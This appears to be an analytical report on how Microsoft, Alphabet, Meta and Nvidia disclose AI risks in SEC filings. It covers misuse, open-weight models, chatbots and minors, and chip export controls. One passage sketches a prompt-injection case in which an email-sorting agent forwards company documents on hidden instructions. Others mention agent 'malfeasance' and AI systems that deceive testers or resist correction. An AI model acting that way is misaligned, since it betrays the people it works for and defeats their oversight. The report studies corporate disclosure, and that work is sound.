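In July 2025, Microsoft mentioned OpenAI in two risk factors. In the AI risk factor, it said the AI it sells may come from Microsoft or from others, "including our strategic partner, OpenAI". In the risk factor on acquisitions and alliances, it cited the partnership as an example of a deal that might not work out. It updated the second passage in its December 10-Q to mention a new agreement it made with OpenAI in October 2025.

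In its fiscal 2026 report, Microsoft dropped OpenAI from the AI risk factor and now refers there only to AI that "Microsoft or third parties" develop. It still mentions the partnership in the passage on acquisitions and alliances, but someone who reads only the AI risk factor would no longer learn that OpenAI supplies an important part of Microsoft's AI.

Microsoft still holds about 27% of OpenAI, counted as if all convertible holdings had become shares, according to its March 10-Q. By the end of March 2026, it had paid $11.8 billion of the $13 billion it had promised OpenAI.

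Microsoft gives no reason for the deletion. It may be buying models from more suppliers and building more of its own. Elsewhere in the fiscal 2026 report, it lists its own AI models among the things that could raise its costs. It also added a risk factor on its cloud and AI strategy, warning that it depends on partners for models and technology. Many of these partners compete with it, and some are also major customers of Azure, its cloud service, who may spend less than Microsoft expects. Microsoft doesn't name any partners in this passage, but OpenAI is an obvious candidate.

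Microsoft's risk factors now present OpenAI as a business arrangement and no longer as a source of the AI that might go wrong. In the passage on alliances, Microsoft warns that it has "limited ability to control or influence third parties" with whom it has arrangements. It applies this warning only to whether its deals will succeed, but the same lack of influence could make it harder to fix a third party's model that behaved badly inside a Microsoft product.

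### How Microsoft words misuse

Microsoft's warning about misuse of its AI is easy to miss. The paragraph has no heading of its own and appears in the strategy and competition part of Item 1A, several pages before the AI risk factor. In the July 2025 filing, it came at the end of a risk factor on the difficulty of building a profitable cloud and AI business. In the fiscal 2026 report, it follows a discussion of how to win and keep customers.

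In the July 2025 version, Microsoft first said that its AI systems "offer users powerful tools and capabilities", which people might use in unintended or inappropriate ways. It then gave examples of fraud and abuse: breaking into accounts, payment fraud, mining cryptocurrency and "launching cyberattacks". These examples covered its cloud and AI services together, and most are ordinary cloud crime. Someone with a stolen credit card can rent servers to mine cryptocurrency without using any AI. Only the cyberattacks suggest a harm that a more capable model would make worse.

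The wording was the same in the December 10-Q. By summer 2026, Microsoft had cut the paragraph to two sentences and removed every example. It now warns that "customers, users, or malicious actors" may misuse its cloud and AI products for "unintended, fraudulent, abusive, or unlawful purposes", and that its efforts to prevent this may fail. Microsoft also added regulatory scrutiny and service disruptions to the list of consequences.

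The new version is broader and clearer about intent, since it refers to malicious people and unlawful purposes. It is also vaguer, and would cover both a student who has a chatbot write an essay and a terrorist who asks one for help with a weapon. Investors learn from either version that misuse could damage Microsoft's reputation, but not whom it might hurt.

Even so, Microsoft goes further than Amazon, which does not mention misuse of its own models. In other risk factors, Microsoft also describes narrower kinds of misuse, warning in both annual reports that people may use AI to impersonate others on its platforms or use its services to generate illegal or harmful content. It adds that customers may deploy its AI products in "high-risk scenarios or utilize them inappropriately", and that it may face legal claims if the products then harm people or businesses.

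### Alphabet's list of harms

The AI risk factor in Alphabet's report for 2025 is about 200 words long, half the length of Microsoft's latest. It begins with a list of risks that Alphabet's AI products may create: harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination, infringement of intellectual property, violation of rights of publicity (people's rights over the commercial use of their name, face or voice), defamation, and problems with privacy, cybersecurity and the protection of minors. For example, a chatbot that falsely calls someone a criminal might lead to a defamation claim.

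Most items on the list are things people can sue over or regulators can punish. Alphabet does not describe how any of these harms would happen, so the list is a better guide to which subjects its lawyers currently worry about than to what its AI might do. Microsoft has no list as compact.

The second paragraph is more general. Alphabet says that some uses of AI "will present ethical issues and may have broad effects on society". It presents the ethical issues as certain and the effects as possible, and it does not say the effects would be bad. Microsoft is blunter, referring to incidents that "cause harm" to society.

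Alphabet then says that it has devoted significant resources to developing and testing its products, but may not be able to find or fix all "AI-related issues, deficiencies, and failures before they arise". This is the most informative part of the risk factor, because a developer of frontier models is telling investors that its testing may miss some failures. Alphabet does not say which failures it tests for, or how likely it is to miss them.

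Finally, Alphabet warns that unintended consequences, uses or customization of its AI may affect "human rights, privacy, employment, or other social concerns". Microsoft lists human rights, privacy and employment in the same order, and also refers to unintended consequences and customization. Microsoft's list appeared three years earlier, and lawyers commonly borrow wording when they draft risk factors, so Alphabet's lawyers probably borrowed from it. The two warnings should therefore not count as independent evidence that both companies examined the same danger and reached the same conclusion.

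Alphabet does not mention agents, human oversight or emotional dependence in its AI risk factor. It says only that the listed harms "may" or "could" happen, not that any already have. In many other places, Alphabet admits to past problems. It writes that its brands "have been" harmed, that its devices "have had" quality issues and that its software has contained errors. Perhaps it has no AI harms to report that it considers serious enough. If it does, it has good reason to follow Microsoft's change, because it lost an appeal in 2021 over risk factors it had not updated.

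Alphabet warns about misuse in a single sentence of a risk factor on low-quality and harmful content. The company says greater use of AI in its products and internal systems may create "increased potential for misuse and abuse", along with new kinds of problematic content. It does not say who would misuse the AI or for what purpose. The rest of the risk factor is about web spam, fraudulent advertising, election interference and content unsuitable for minors, so the warning probably refers mainly to people who use AI to flood Alphabet's services with such material.

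In a separate risk factor on safety and content review, Alphabet says it may discover "activities that threaten people's safety on- or off-line". This describes harm to outsiders more strongly than most of Alphabet's AI text does, but it concerns misuse of the company's services in general and does not mention AI.

### Attackers who use AI

Both companies warn that attackers are using AI, and Microsoft has quickly expanded its warning. In its fiscal 2025 report, Microsoft warned in one sentence that attackers "may also utilize emerging technologies, such as AI and machine learning", and it repeated that sentence unchanged in the December 10-Q.

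In the March 10-Q, Microsoft removed the word "may" and said that attackers use AI to write and improve malicious code and messages, search for targets automatically, and quickly try out new versions of an attack. As a result, Microsoft has less time to notice and respond to threats. Microsoft added that AI may develop faster than the security products, controls and industry standards meant to protect its customers.

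Microsoft adds three further warnings in its fiscal 2026 report. It says that attackers use AI to find and exploit software weaknesses faster, and that they use "AI-assisted techniques" to trick employees and customers into giving away passwords. Attackers can already study a fix that Microsoft publishes to work out what was wrong with the old version, then attack everyone who has not yet installed the fix. Microsoft now warns that they may do this "potentially with the assistance of artificial intelligence".

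Alphabet discusses AI's role in security attacks in two places. It says that attacks "increasingly use AI", and that AI may make them worse when outsiders exploit it to get into Alphabet's or other companies' systems. In its most concrete example, an attacker could use AI to pose as a senior manager and persuade an employee to grant access. Alphabet does not describe the method, which might be a phone call in a copy of the manager's voice.

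These security warnings are the most specific AI warnings from either company, perhaps because both companies already describe attackers, methods and losses in detail and need only add what AI changes. They are also safe warnings to give, since the people at fault are criminals and foreign governments. The passages describe misuse, which causes external harm to customers whose data the attackers steal. Neither company says in these passages that the attackers might be using a model it built, so a reader has to infer this by combining them with the misuse paragraphs.

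### AI as a way in for attackers

In July 2025, Microsoft also warned that generative AI in its internal systems "may create new attack surfaces", or more points where someone can try to break in. By December, the warning also covered AI in other companies' systems. In the March 10-Q, Microsoft replaced "generative AI models" with a longer list that includes "autonomous or semi-autonomous agents", and kept this wording in the fiscal 2026 report.

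An agent is a tempting target because it can read messages and act on them. Suppose an employee has an agent that sorts email and can open company files. An attacker might send an email with hidden instructions to forward certain documents to an outside address. If the agent followed them, the attacker would get the documents without cracking a password. Microsoft does not give an example like this, but its reference to agents would cover this sort of attack.

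The hazard is close to loss of control, because the agent acts against the wishes of the people it works for. But Microsoft describes an adversary causing this, so the passage is about security and misuse and does not cover an agent that goes wrong on its own.

Microsoft also changed its warning about AI in its products. In July 2025, it warned that features relying on generative AI "can be susceptible to security threats". By March 2026, the warning also covered software written by AI. In the fiscal 2026 report, the passage covers only AI-written code. Microsoft warns that such code "could include errors, deficiencies, or vulnerabilities" that expose it to attack.

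Alphabet warns that products and internal systems that rely on AI may face "unanticipated security threats" because the company and the wider market are still learning about AI security. The passage does not mention agents or AI-written code. Microsoft's security passage did not mention agents until spring 2026, a few months after Alphabet filed, so timing may partly explain the difference.

### Laws and lawsuits

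Both companies come closest to discussing the most severe dangers in their passages on regulation. Microsoft has listed "frontier model safety" as a subject of AI laws since at least July 2025. In its fiscal 2026 report, it added that governments may restrict the development, deployment or availability of advanced AI models, or access to them across borders, on grounds of "safety, cybersecurity, or national security". The March 10-Q did not contain this sentence.

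Alphabet describes the laws in more detail. It counts more than 1,000 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025 and names two that passed, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. It says both impose safety and reporting duties on developers of frontier models. It also describes the European Union's AI Act, which sets transparency, safety and copyright requirements for general-purpose models. However, it notes that the White House has prioritized deregulation.

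In these passages, the risk both companies describe is that laws could bring compliance costs, fines or the loss of a market. Neither company explains what dangers the laws are supposed to prevent. Microsoft says that a government might block an advanced model on safety grounds, but doesn't say what such a model might do. The added sentence is still a real change, because Microsoft now treats the safety of advanced models as something that could stop it from selling them.

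Microsoft describes copyright more plainly as a present cost than any other AI risk. In the fiscal 2026 report, it refers to "current copyright infringement and other claims" over the training, operation and output of AI. It says that settling such claims may require it to pay for licenses or data, redesign products or stop selling them. It may also have to compensate customers who are sued, because it has promised to cover some of their losses.

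## How Meta describes the risks of its AI work

Meta's heading on AI begins "We may not be successful in our artificial intelligence initiatives" and adds that this could hurt Meta's business, reputation or financial results. Microsoft's and Alphabet's headings begin instead with issues that arise from developing and using AI. Investors who read only Meta's headings would learn that an expensive project might fail, but would see no mention that it might harm people.

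Meta has used the same heading for its AI risk factor since its annual report for 2023. That report also included a risk factor about the metaverse, the virtual world that Meta hopes will succeed today's internet. Its heading began "We may not be successful in our metaverse strategy and investments" and ended with the same words about business, reputation and financial results as the AI heading. Meta's lawyers probably reused standard wording for large, uncertain investments, so the AI heading is weak evidence of how the company ranks the dangers of AI.

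### When AI got its own risk factor

Meta's 10-K for 2023, filed in February 2024, was its first annual report with a separate risk factor on AI. Microsoft had included one since fiscal 2018. Meta had published a much shorter version in a 2023 quarterly report, warning that AI training data, content and applications might be biased, offensive, harmful or illegal.

The risk factor grew from about 650 words in the report for 2023 to about 950 in the *Form 10-Q* for the quarter to March 2026, which Meta filed at the end of April. The later version was more than twice the length of Microsoft's.

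Meta has not always made its discussion of AI risks easy to find. Item 1A of Meta's *Annual Report 2024*, which contains the 10-K for that year, is 35 pages long, so SEC rules required a summary. None of the summary's 19 bullet points covers Meta's AI projects, and AI appears only in the name of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. The summary doesn't mention the metaverse either, so Meta may have meant its bullet point on new products to cover both.

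### The hazards and their consequences

In its report for 2023, Meta listed eleven areas in which its AI work creates risks, and all eleven are still on the list: harmful or illegal content, accuracy, misinformation, bias, discrimination, toxicity, infringement of intellectual property, defamation, privacy, cybersecurity, and sanctions and export controls.

The table shows what Meta added later. "General harm" means harm to Meta's business, reputation or financial results. Meta doesn't list separate consequences for the subjects on its main list, so the table uses this one from the end of the paragraph containing that list.

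| Hazard | Added in the report for 2024 | Added by March 2026 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does not improve Meta's products or profits | Investments may fail in the longer term | The whole AI strategy may never succeed | Harm to business and finances |
| Harmful or illegal content, inaccuracy, bias, discrimination, toxicity | Nothing | Nothing | General harm |
| Misinformation, including about elections | Deepfakes | Nothing | General harm |
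| Infringement, defamation, privacy and cybersecurity problems | Nothing | Nothing | General harm |
| Sanctions and export controls | Nothing | Nothing | General harm |
| Consumer protection problems | New hazard | Nothing | General harm |
| Product liability | Absent | New hazard | General harm |
| Activities that threaten people's safety or well-being | Nothing | Younger users; "other societal harms" | General harm |
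| New or inconsistent AI laws | The EU's AI Act, as an example | More areas of existing law | Cost of adapting; changes to products in some places |
| Other companies' patents | Nothing | Nothing | Meta cannot make, use or sell some AI features |
| Dependence on scarce resources, such as chips | Training data, computing power and energy | Specialist staff; other companies' models | Meta is less able to develop and run AI |
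| Misuse of AI that Meta releases | Targeted phishing | "Other societal harms" | General harm; legal liability |

Meta names many hazards but rarely explains how one would lead to a loss. For example, it does not say how a biased model would cost it money. It also raises export controls without saying whether it means the risk of losing access to a market or the risk of a sanctioned group using its models. Alphabet's list has the same weakness.

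Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. In risk factors other than the one on AI, it lists uncertainty about regulation or advertisers' own legal obligations, "including with respect to artificial intelligence", as one reason advertisers might spend less. It also warns that users may spend less time on its services if features built with generative AI fail. A scandal over AI-generated content could therefore reduce Meta's revenue even if no court fined it, although Meta does not make this connection in the AI risk factor.

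Meta refers most clearly to external harm when it mentions activities that threaten people's safety or well-being "on- or offline". It has included this phrase in its AI risk factor since the report for 2023, while Alphabet uses almost the same words about misuse of its services in general. Meta does not describe the activities, which could range from harassment to a physical attack. Nothing in the wording suggests catastrophic harm.

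By the March 2026 text, Meta had added "models" to the third-party resources it needs to develop and deploy AI, alongside hardware, network capacity and computing power. It warns that it cannot control the availability or price of these resources. Meta may therefore depend on a competitor's model for some of its work, even though it builds frontier models itself.

### Models that Meta releases openly

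Meta has released the weights of many models, including those in its Llama family. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer has no practical way to take the copy back. Open release lets researchers and small companies build on the technology cheaply, but it also gives criminals the same access.

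Since its report for 2023, Meta has included a paragraph on the risk that third parties will misuse its AI technology. Meta says it makes this technology available under open-source, commercial and non-commercial licenses, and may not have "insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" who use it. It says it therefore cannot guarantee that they will not use it for "improper purposes".

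Meta then lists these purposes:

- spreading illegal, inaccurate, defamatory or harmful content
- infringing or misappropriating intellectual property
- furthering bias or discrimination
- carrying out cyberattacks
- violating privacy
- threatening people's safety or well-being
- developing competing technologies

Meta tells investors that outsiders may use its models to attack computer systems or endanger people, and that it may have no way of knowing. It describes misuse more directly than Amazon, Microsoft or Alphabet does.

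Meta's admission that it "may not" have control still understates the problem, because it clearly has very little control over a model that a stranger has downloaded and altered. Meta may have hedged because the paragraph also covers commercial licenses, under which it can set terms for known customers. Meta does not use the word "weights" in the paragraph or explain that a release is practically irreversible. If testers found a dangerous ability in one of its hosted chatbots, Meta could switch the chatbot off, but it could do little more than warn people about the same ability in a model whose weights were already public.

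Meta says it may reduce the risk through "technical measures" and restrictions in its contracts, but that it cannot guarantee these will work. A contract might deter an established company with a reputation to protect, but it would do much less to deter an anonymous fraudster, whom Meta would have to identify before enforcing it.

The paragraph has changed little in more than two years. Meta added "spear phishing" (deceptive messages written for a particular person) in its report for 2024, and "other societal harms" by March 2026. Over the same period, AI models became much better at writing software and finding security flaws, which makes an openly released model more useful to an attacker. Meta has not added chemical or biological weapons to the list, so investors would have to infer that the general phrase about people's safety covers them.

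The paragraph describes misuse and external harm. The word "control" in it refers to control that Meta may lack over the people who use its models, not to loss of control as AI researchers use the term.

### Chatbots and minors

Until early 2025, Meta treated chatbots mainly as a product that might not make money. In its reports for 2023 and 2024, the risk factor on new products listed "conversational AIs" alongside stickers and editing tools. Meta warned there that costs were substantial and profits uncertain. The AI risk factor in those reports did not mention chatbots or younger users.

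Elsewhere, Meta did warn about scrutiny of its treatment of younger users, limits on advertising to people under 18, and laws on young people's use of social media. In the report for 2024, it also described an attempt by Nevada's attorney general to stop it from offering default end-to-end encryption on Messenger to residents under 18. In these passages, which concern social media and messaging, Meta did not warn that a child might come to harm in a conversation with an AI.

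By March 2026, Meta had added "including with respect to younger users" to the phrase about threats to people's safety or well-being. It had also disclosed that it had faced media and government scrutiny over "AI and AI chatbots". The scrutiny included inquiries and investigations by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, and by members of Congress and state attorneys general.

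The second addition is more informative because it reports investigations that have already begun. Meta has good reason not to present them as a mere possibility, since its shareholders sued over the hypothetical wording of its Cambridge Analytica warning. But Meta tells investors only who is investigating. It does not describe any conversation, injury or allegation involving its chatbots, or estimate what the inquiries might cost.

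Microsoft warns about companion systems and risks to children but doesn't report an investigation, which is almost the reverse of Meta's approach. An investor would have to read both companies' filings to learn about both the hazard and the government's response.

Other additions to Meta's risk factor fit the same change. By March 2026, Meta had added product liability to its main list of AI risks and to its list of the areas of law that governments are applying, or considering applying, to AI. It had also changed "scrutiny" to "scrutiny and enforcement", and "review" to "review and investigation". In a product liability claim, a plaintiff could argue that a chatbot is a defective product. Microsoft had added product liability to its AI risk factor by December 2025, so Meta's experience with chatbots is unlikely to be the only reason Meta added it.

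Since its report for 2023, Meta has also said it is unclear how laws on "intermediary liability" will apply to content generated by AI. The main such law in the United States is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from many claims over what their users post. If a stranger sends a teenager a dangerous message on Instagram, Meta can argue that the stranger wrote it, but that argument is much harder to make if Meta's own chatbot wrote the message. Meta does not state this distinction, but it is probably one of the most important differences between its social media and AI businesses.

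Meta's longer passages on minors in the March 2026 filing still mostly concern social media. They describe Australia's ban on accounts for children under 16, name seven US states with laws that restrict services for minors, and mention claims by younger users over content that Meta's products showed or recommended to them. Similar rules could later apply to chatbots.

One of the disputes, an FTC proceeding that Meta is challenging, could affect AI directly. The FTC accuses Meta of breaking a children's privacy law and failing to comply properly with an earlier privacy order. If Meta loses, the FTC's proposed order would forbid it from using minors' data for any commercial purpose and significantly limit its ability to launch new or modified products. Meta does not mention AI when it describes these limits, but they would presumably cover new chatbots and the use of teenagers' conversations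 to train them.

### Superintelligence as an investment and a risk

Superintelligence usually means AI much more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. When Meta (2025) reported its second-quarter results, Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, said the goal was personal superintelligence for everyone. The AI risk factor in the annual report Meta filed earlier that year did not contain the word.

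By March 2026, Meta had used the word "superintelligence" twice in the AI risk factor. The first use is about spending. Meta now writes of investments in "generative AI and superintelligence", where it once wrote only of "generative AI", and adds that it has significantly increased its spending on infrastructure and expects to spend more. The risk it describes here is financial, because the investments may not succeed.

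In the other mention, Meta says that its AI-related efforts, "particularly those related to generative AI and superintelligence", expose it to harmful content, bias, infringement and the other subjects on its main list. The list is the same as in the report for 2024, except that Meta added product liability. Although Meta now refers to a technology that could surpass its own engineers, it added no hazard that only such a technology would create. For example, it does not warn that a system might deceive the people testing it, resist correction or take actions that its developers could not reverse.

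Meta does not define superintelligence in the risk factor or say when it expects to build it. It presents superintelligence as a more ambitious project with the familiar risks of defamation, discrimination and lawsuits, so investors who know the term only from this list might take it to mean a more capable chatbot.

Meta has also added "superintelligence" to the risk factor on its brands, in a list of subjects on which it expects scrutiny from the media, lawmakers and regulators. The list had long included generative AI and younger users. Meta says that scrutiny of its decisions on these subjects has already hurt its reputation, but does not attribute any of that damage to superintelligence in particular.

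In its risk factor on competition, Meta uses the more ordinary term "frontier AI models" and says that it competes with other companies to develop them. In its report for 2023, Meta mentioned AI there mainly as a technology that might produce new rival products. Meta now warns that it could lose users and advertising revenue if it falls behind, but it does not warn that competition might lead companies to release models before they are safe.

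By March 2026, Meta had added to the end of its AI risk factor that "AI may not develop in accordance with our expectations". Meta is warning that the market for AI may disappoint, though out of context the sentence could be read as a warning that a system might turn out differently from what its makers intended. Meta copied it almost word for word from a sentence about the metaverse that it had used since at least the report for 2023. In both cases, the same remarks about uncertain demand and changing product plans follow.

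### AI agents as a security problem

Meta comes closer to describing misbehaving AI in its cybersecurity risk factor. In the March 2026 filing, it lists what could defeat its efforts to protect data, including "employee, contractor, AI agent, or vendor error or malfeasance". Malfeasance means wrongdoing, so on a literal reading Meta is telling investors that its security could fail through wrongdoing by an AI agent, as it could through wrongdoing by an employee.

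The literal reading may be too strong, because someone could have added "AI agent" to an existing list of people and companies without considering whether software can commit malfeasance. The word "error" also covers most of the likely cases, such as an agent that sends a confidential file to the wrong address. Still, Meta treats the agent itself as a possible cause of failure, while Microsoft's security warnings describe agents mainly as a way in for attackers. Meta does not say it might be unable to stop the agent, so the passage does not describe a loss of control.

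Meta also warns that attackers may trick AI agents into disclosing information. It names "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. The systems at risk include Meta's internal tools and agents that its users rely on, so the attacks could also harm people outside Meta.

In the same passage, Meta says that its AI work and its efforts to launch products "in a timely manner" have introduced "additional risks and vulnerabilities that are not fully mitigated". Risk factors do not usually admit to existing problems. Meta gives no examples, and almost any large technology company could say the same about its software. But Meta acknowledges that it has already accepted some security risk in developing and launching products, which is more candid than anything in its AI risk factor.

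Meta warns that attackers might steal its model weights and source code. The warning makes little sense for weights that Meta has already published, which suggests that it keeps at least some valuable models private. Meta cites the compromise of valuable intellectual property but doesn't say what a thief might do with the weights. A stolen model could be misused in all the ways that Meta describes for the models it releases.

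Like Microsoft, Meta warns that attackers are using generative and agentic AI. It adds that AI has made it possible to find security flaws "at unprecedented speed and scale" across the industry, perhaps faster than Meta and other companies can fix them. This is the only danger Meta describes that grows directly with the abilities of AI models. Meta does not say whether its own models contribute to the problem.

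The phrase "loss of control" appears in the same filing, in a passage on privacy law. Meta warns there that it may have to pay damages for "loss of control of data without other damage", meaning that people may be able to claim money for losing control of their personal information even if they suffered no other harm.

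## How Nvidia describes responsible use and export controls

Nvidia mainly sells graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips other companies use to train and run AI models, and the networking equipment that connects thousands of them into one machine. Like Meta with its open models, Nvidia has little control over how people use its products once they have them. For example, a customer could use the same servers to design medicines or weapons.

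Nvidia writes far more about government responses to this danger than about the danger itself. Its risk factor on the responsible use of its technologies is a single paragraph. In its *Form 10-Q* for the quarter to April 26, 2026, the risk factor on laws and export controls is about 4,000 words long, roughly four times the length of Meta's AI risk factor.

### The paragraph on responsible use

Nvidia warns in a heading in its *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2025, filed in February 2025, that issues with the responsible use of its technologies, including AI, may lead to reputational or financial harm and liability. The text under the heading mostly covers the risk that Nvidia might offer or enable AI products that have unintended consequences, infringe intellectual property or publicity rights, or cause controversy over human rights, privacy or employment.

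Human rights, privacy and employment also appear together in Microsoft's and Alphabet's AI risk factors, so this is probably another case of lawyers borrowing wording. The verb "enable" suits Nvidia better than the other companies, because a chip supplier can be drawn into controversy over a product that someone else designed and sold.

The consequences are damage to the brand, weaker competitiveness and legal liability. Nvidia also warns that people may lose confidence in AI if the company fails to address concerns about responsible use, whether by itself or by others, and that this could slow adoption. Slower adoption would be serious for Nvidia because its sales depend on other companies' AI spending. The mention of use by others is the closest the paragraph comes to misuse by customers, and Nvidia does not describe a customer who sets out to hurt people.

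The April 2026 10-Q also includes responsible use of AI in a list of subjects on which Nvidia must obey the law, between health and safety requirements and sustainability. A longer passage covers laws on AI itself but does not mention their purpose. Nvidia, which builds models as well as chips, warns that the European Union's AI Act and new US state laws may affect its ability to "train, deploy, or release AI models". It adds that restrictions on the hardware and software used to develop frontier models could delay or halt its customers' new systems and leave Nvidia with fewer customers.

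### Misuse as a cause of regulation

Nvidia's risk factor on export controls refers to concerns about third parties using AI for "purposes contrary to local governmental interests", including the "misuse" of AI applications and models. Nvidia says these concerns have already led governments to restrict products that can train or run large language models, and may do so again. The restrictions prevent customers from buying or using some systems that contain Nvidia's products, which hurts its business.

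In this passage, Nvidia describes the restriction as the risk, and misuse only as the reason for the restriction. It neither accepts nor disputes that the misuse happens. The phrase about governmental interests is broad enough to cover both an army that uses AI to choose targets and a dissident who uses a chatbot to write leaflets.

Under the definitions used for the other companies, the passage counts as a mention of misuse. It is more direct than Amazon's, which covers only attacks on Amazon's own security. It does not count as a mention of external harm because Nvidia identifies no victim except itself.

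### How the export rules developed

Under US export controls, the government can require a company to get a license before it ships a product to a particular country or customer. It can then grant the license, with or without conditions, delay it or refuse it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. For AI chips, it sets thresholds for measures such as total processing performance and how fast a chip exchanges data with its memory or with other chips.

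The table combines the chronology in the April 2026 10-Q with the updated version in Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* for the quarter to July 26, 2026.

| Date | Government action | Effect, according to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | License requirement for exports to China and Russia | Covers A100 and H100 chips and systems containing them |
| July 2023 | Further requirement for certain customers and regions | Extends to some countries in the Middle East |
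| October 2023 | Requirement for all chips above certain performance thresholds | Adds more chips and countries, and companies with Chinese parents |
| January 2025 | AI diffusion rule, with three tiers of countries | Would have required licenses worldwide |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 chip | A $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments |
| May 2025 | Government announces it will withdraw the diffusion rule | Uncertainty over its replacement |
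| August 2025 | Licenses for some H20 sales to China | China's government restricts the sales |
| February 2026 | Licenses for small amounts of the H200 chip | "A fraction" of the permitted shipments by July |

Nvidia's chronology omits October 2022, when BIS issued its first broad rule on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The August entry seems to include that rule, since it mentions chipmaking equipment, which the rule covered. The rule made little practical difference to Nvidia, because the government had already told it in August that it needed licenses for its best chips.

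After the 2022 restrictions, Nvidia developed the A800 and H800 for China. These chips stayed within the limits because they exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the A100 and H100 did. The October 2023 thresholds covered both, along with the RTX 4090, a chip for video games. Nvidia then sold the weaker H20 in China until the US government restricted that too.

Nvidia (2025) reported the lost sales in its results for the quarter to April 27, 2025. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20 products that quarter before the government told it about the H20 requirement on April 9. It was unable to ship a further $2.5 billion, about a third of its expected H20 sales for the quarter.

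The diffusion rule would have applied much more widely. It put most countries in a middle tier, where buyers of Nvidia's data center products would have faced what the company calls a "complex and burdensome" licensing scheme. The government announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, but more than a year later Nvidia still warned investors that it did not know what would replace it.

These dates also explain most of the growth in the risk factor. Nvidia filed its fiscal 2022 report in March 2022, before any of the events in the table. Its fiscal 2023 report could cover only the first round of restrictions, its fiscal 2024 report could add the two rounds of 2023, and its fiscal 2025 report came out a few weeks after the diffusion rule. By April 2026, the risk factor that contains the chronology took up more than half of the roughly seven pages of Item 1A in the 10-Q.

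### The government's reason

When BIS issued its rule in October 2022, it said China used advanced chips and supercomputers to produce military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, and to improve military planning and autonomous weapons. It also cited human rights abuses. Some of these uses would be misuse of AI that could kill many people.

Nvidia has reported the government's reasons elsewhere. It disclosed the August 2022 restrictions in a Form 8-K, a notice of important events between a company's regular reports, and included the government's explanation that the chips might go to military users in China and Russia. In its April 2025 8-K on the H20, Nvidia reported the government's concern that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

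The 2026 chronology includes neither explanation. The word "military" does not appear in the April 2026 version of the risk factor. Nvidia refers instead to "the risks and strategic importance" of AI and to rising geopolitical tensions. In this version, Nvidia specifies which chips need a license for Vietnam but does not explain why the government restricts where they go.

The omission matters even to an investor who cares only about money, because the reason for a rule affects how long it is likely to last. A government might give up a restriction meant to protect domestic industry for a trade deal, but as AI improves, it has more reason to tighten one meant to keep AI out of another country's weapons. Nvidia warns that the rules are likely to become stricter, but it leaves out the reason for them, which is the most useful evidence for that forecast.

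Nvidia comes closest to explaining the worry behind export controls when it discusses its networking equipment. It warns that the government may restrict this equipment to stop buyers from creating "large clusters for frontier model training". Investors can at least learn from this that the government wants to limit who can build the most capable models, but Nvidia does not say what harm someone might do with such a model.

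### How the danger becomes lost sales

In contrast, Nvidia describes step by step how export controls damage its business. A new rule blocks a sale, and Nvidia is left with chips it made for customers who can no longer buy them. Buyers elsewhere worry that their country will be next. Some choose a supplier outside the United States, or design US chips out of their products to avoid the paperwork. Foreign competitors gain money and software developers, which helps them compete with Nvidia everywhere.

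Nvidia writes about export controls mostly in the past or present tense. It says that they have harmed its competitive position and that it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's market for data center computing. Nvidia acknowledges harm to itself from regulation far more readily than Alphabet, for example, acknowledges that its AI has hurt anyone.

The passage also reads in places like an argument against the controls. Nvidia says the controls affect it disproportionately and may increase investment in its foreign competitors. Both points may well be right and are relevant to investors. But the government argues that slowing China's military use of AI is worth some lost sales, and Nvidia tells investors only about the harm to business.

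Nvidia also warns that the U.S. government might require chips to report their location, or to slow down or stop working if they detect unauthorized use. A supporter would say that this could expose smuggling and make stolen or diverted chips useless. Nvidia objects that such a mechanism could create security vulnerabilities, since anyone who found a way to trigger it could disable a customer's data center. It adds that U.S. proposals alone led China's government to question publicly whether the H20 chip had built-in vulnerabilities, which discouraged customers. Nvidia says the H20 has no such vulnerabilities.

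China's own restrictions became more prominent in Nvidia's filings over the summer of 2026. In the April 10-Q, Nvidia said it had earned nothing from its H200 licenses and did not know whether China would allow imports. It also said that US officials expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue from licensed sales. In the July 10-Q, it dropped the sentence about the 15% share and said that the Chinese government had restricted sales of both the H20 and the H200. The few H200 shipments it had made made up less than 1% of its data center revenue for the quarter. The chips have to pass through the United States for inspection and so incur a 25% import tariff, none of which Nvidia had managed to pass on to customers.

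### The position in late 2026

Shipments to China then picked up briefly. Nvidia sent $2.4 billion of products from the H200's generation there in the quarter to October 25, 2026, according to IANS's *US securities regulator probing Nvidia's investor disclosures* (2026). In its forecast for the following quarter, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data center computing in China.

BIS issued the replacement for the diffusion rule on November 19. It covers companies that use chips without importing them, such as a Chinese developer that rents computing power over the internet from a data center in Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a license if they are for a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under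 a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, although companies with US headquarters can qualify for an exemption. BIS said it added the five countries because of the risk of diversion.

The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, 박 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* for the South Korean news site iNews24. That is about 760 H100 chips, a small fraction of what a developer would use to train a frontier model. The new rule also formally repeals the diffusion rule, which the government never enforced.

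Nvidia warned investors in both its April and July 10-Qs that the replacement rule might add license requirements, and that Congress was considering a bill to stop cloud companies from serving customers with a Chinese parent. BIS has now restricted much the same business without waiting for Congress. None of the other four companies' AI warnings is specific enough to check against events in this way.

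### Chip smuggling

License requirements have given people a reason to smuggle chips through front companies or third countries. Nvidia covers this in one paragraph, identical in the April and July 10-Qs. The company says it helps the authorities with "attempted diversion", but has no physical control of its products after a sale and must rely on its customers' and partners' compliance programs.

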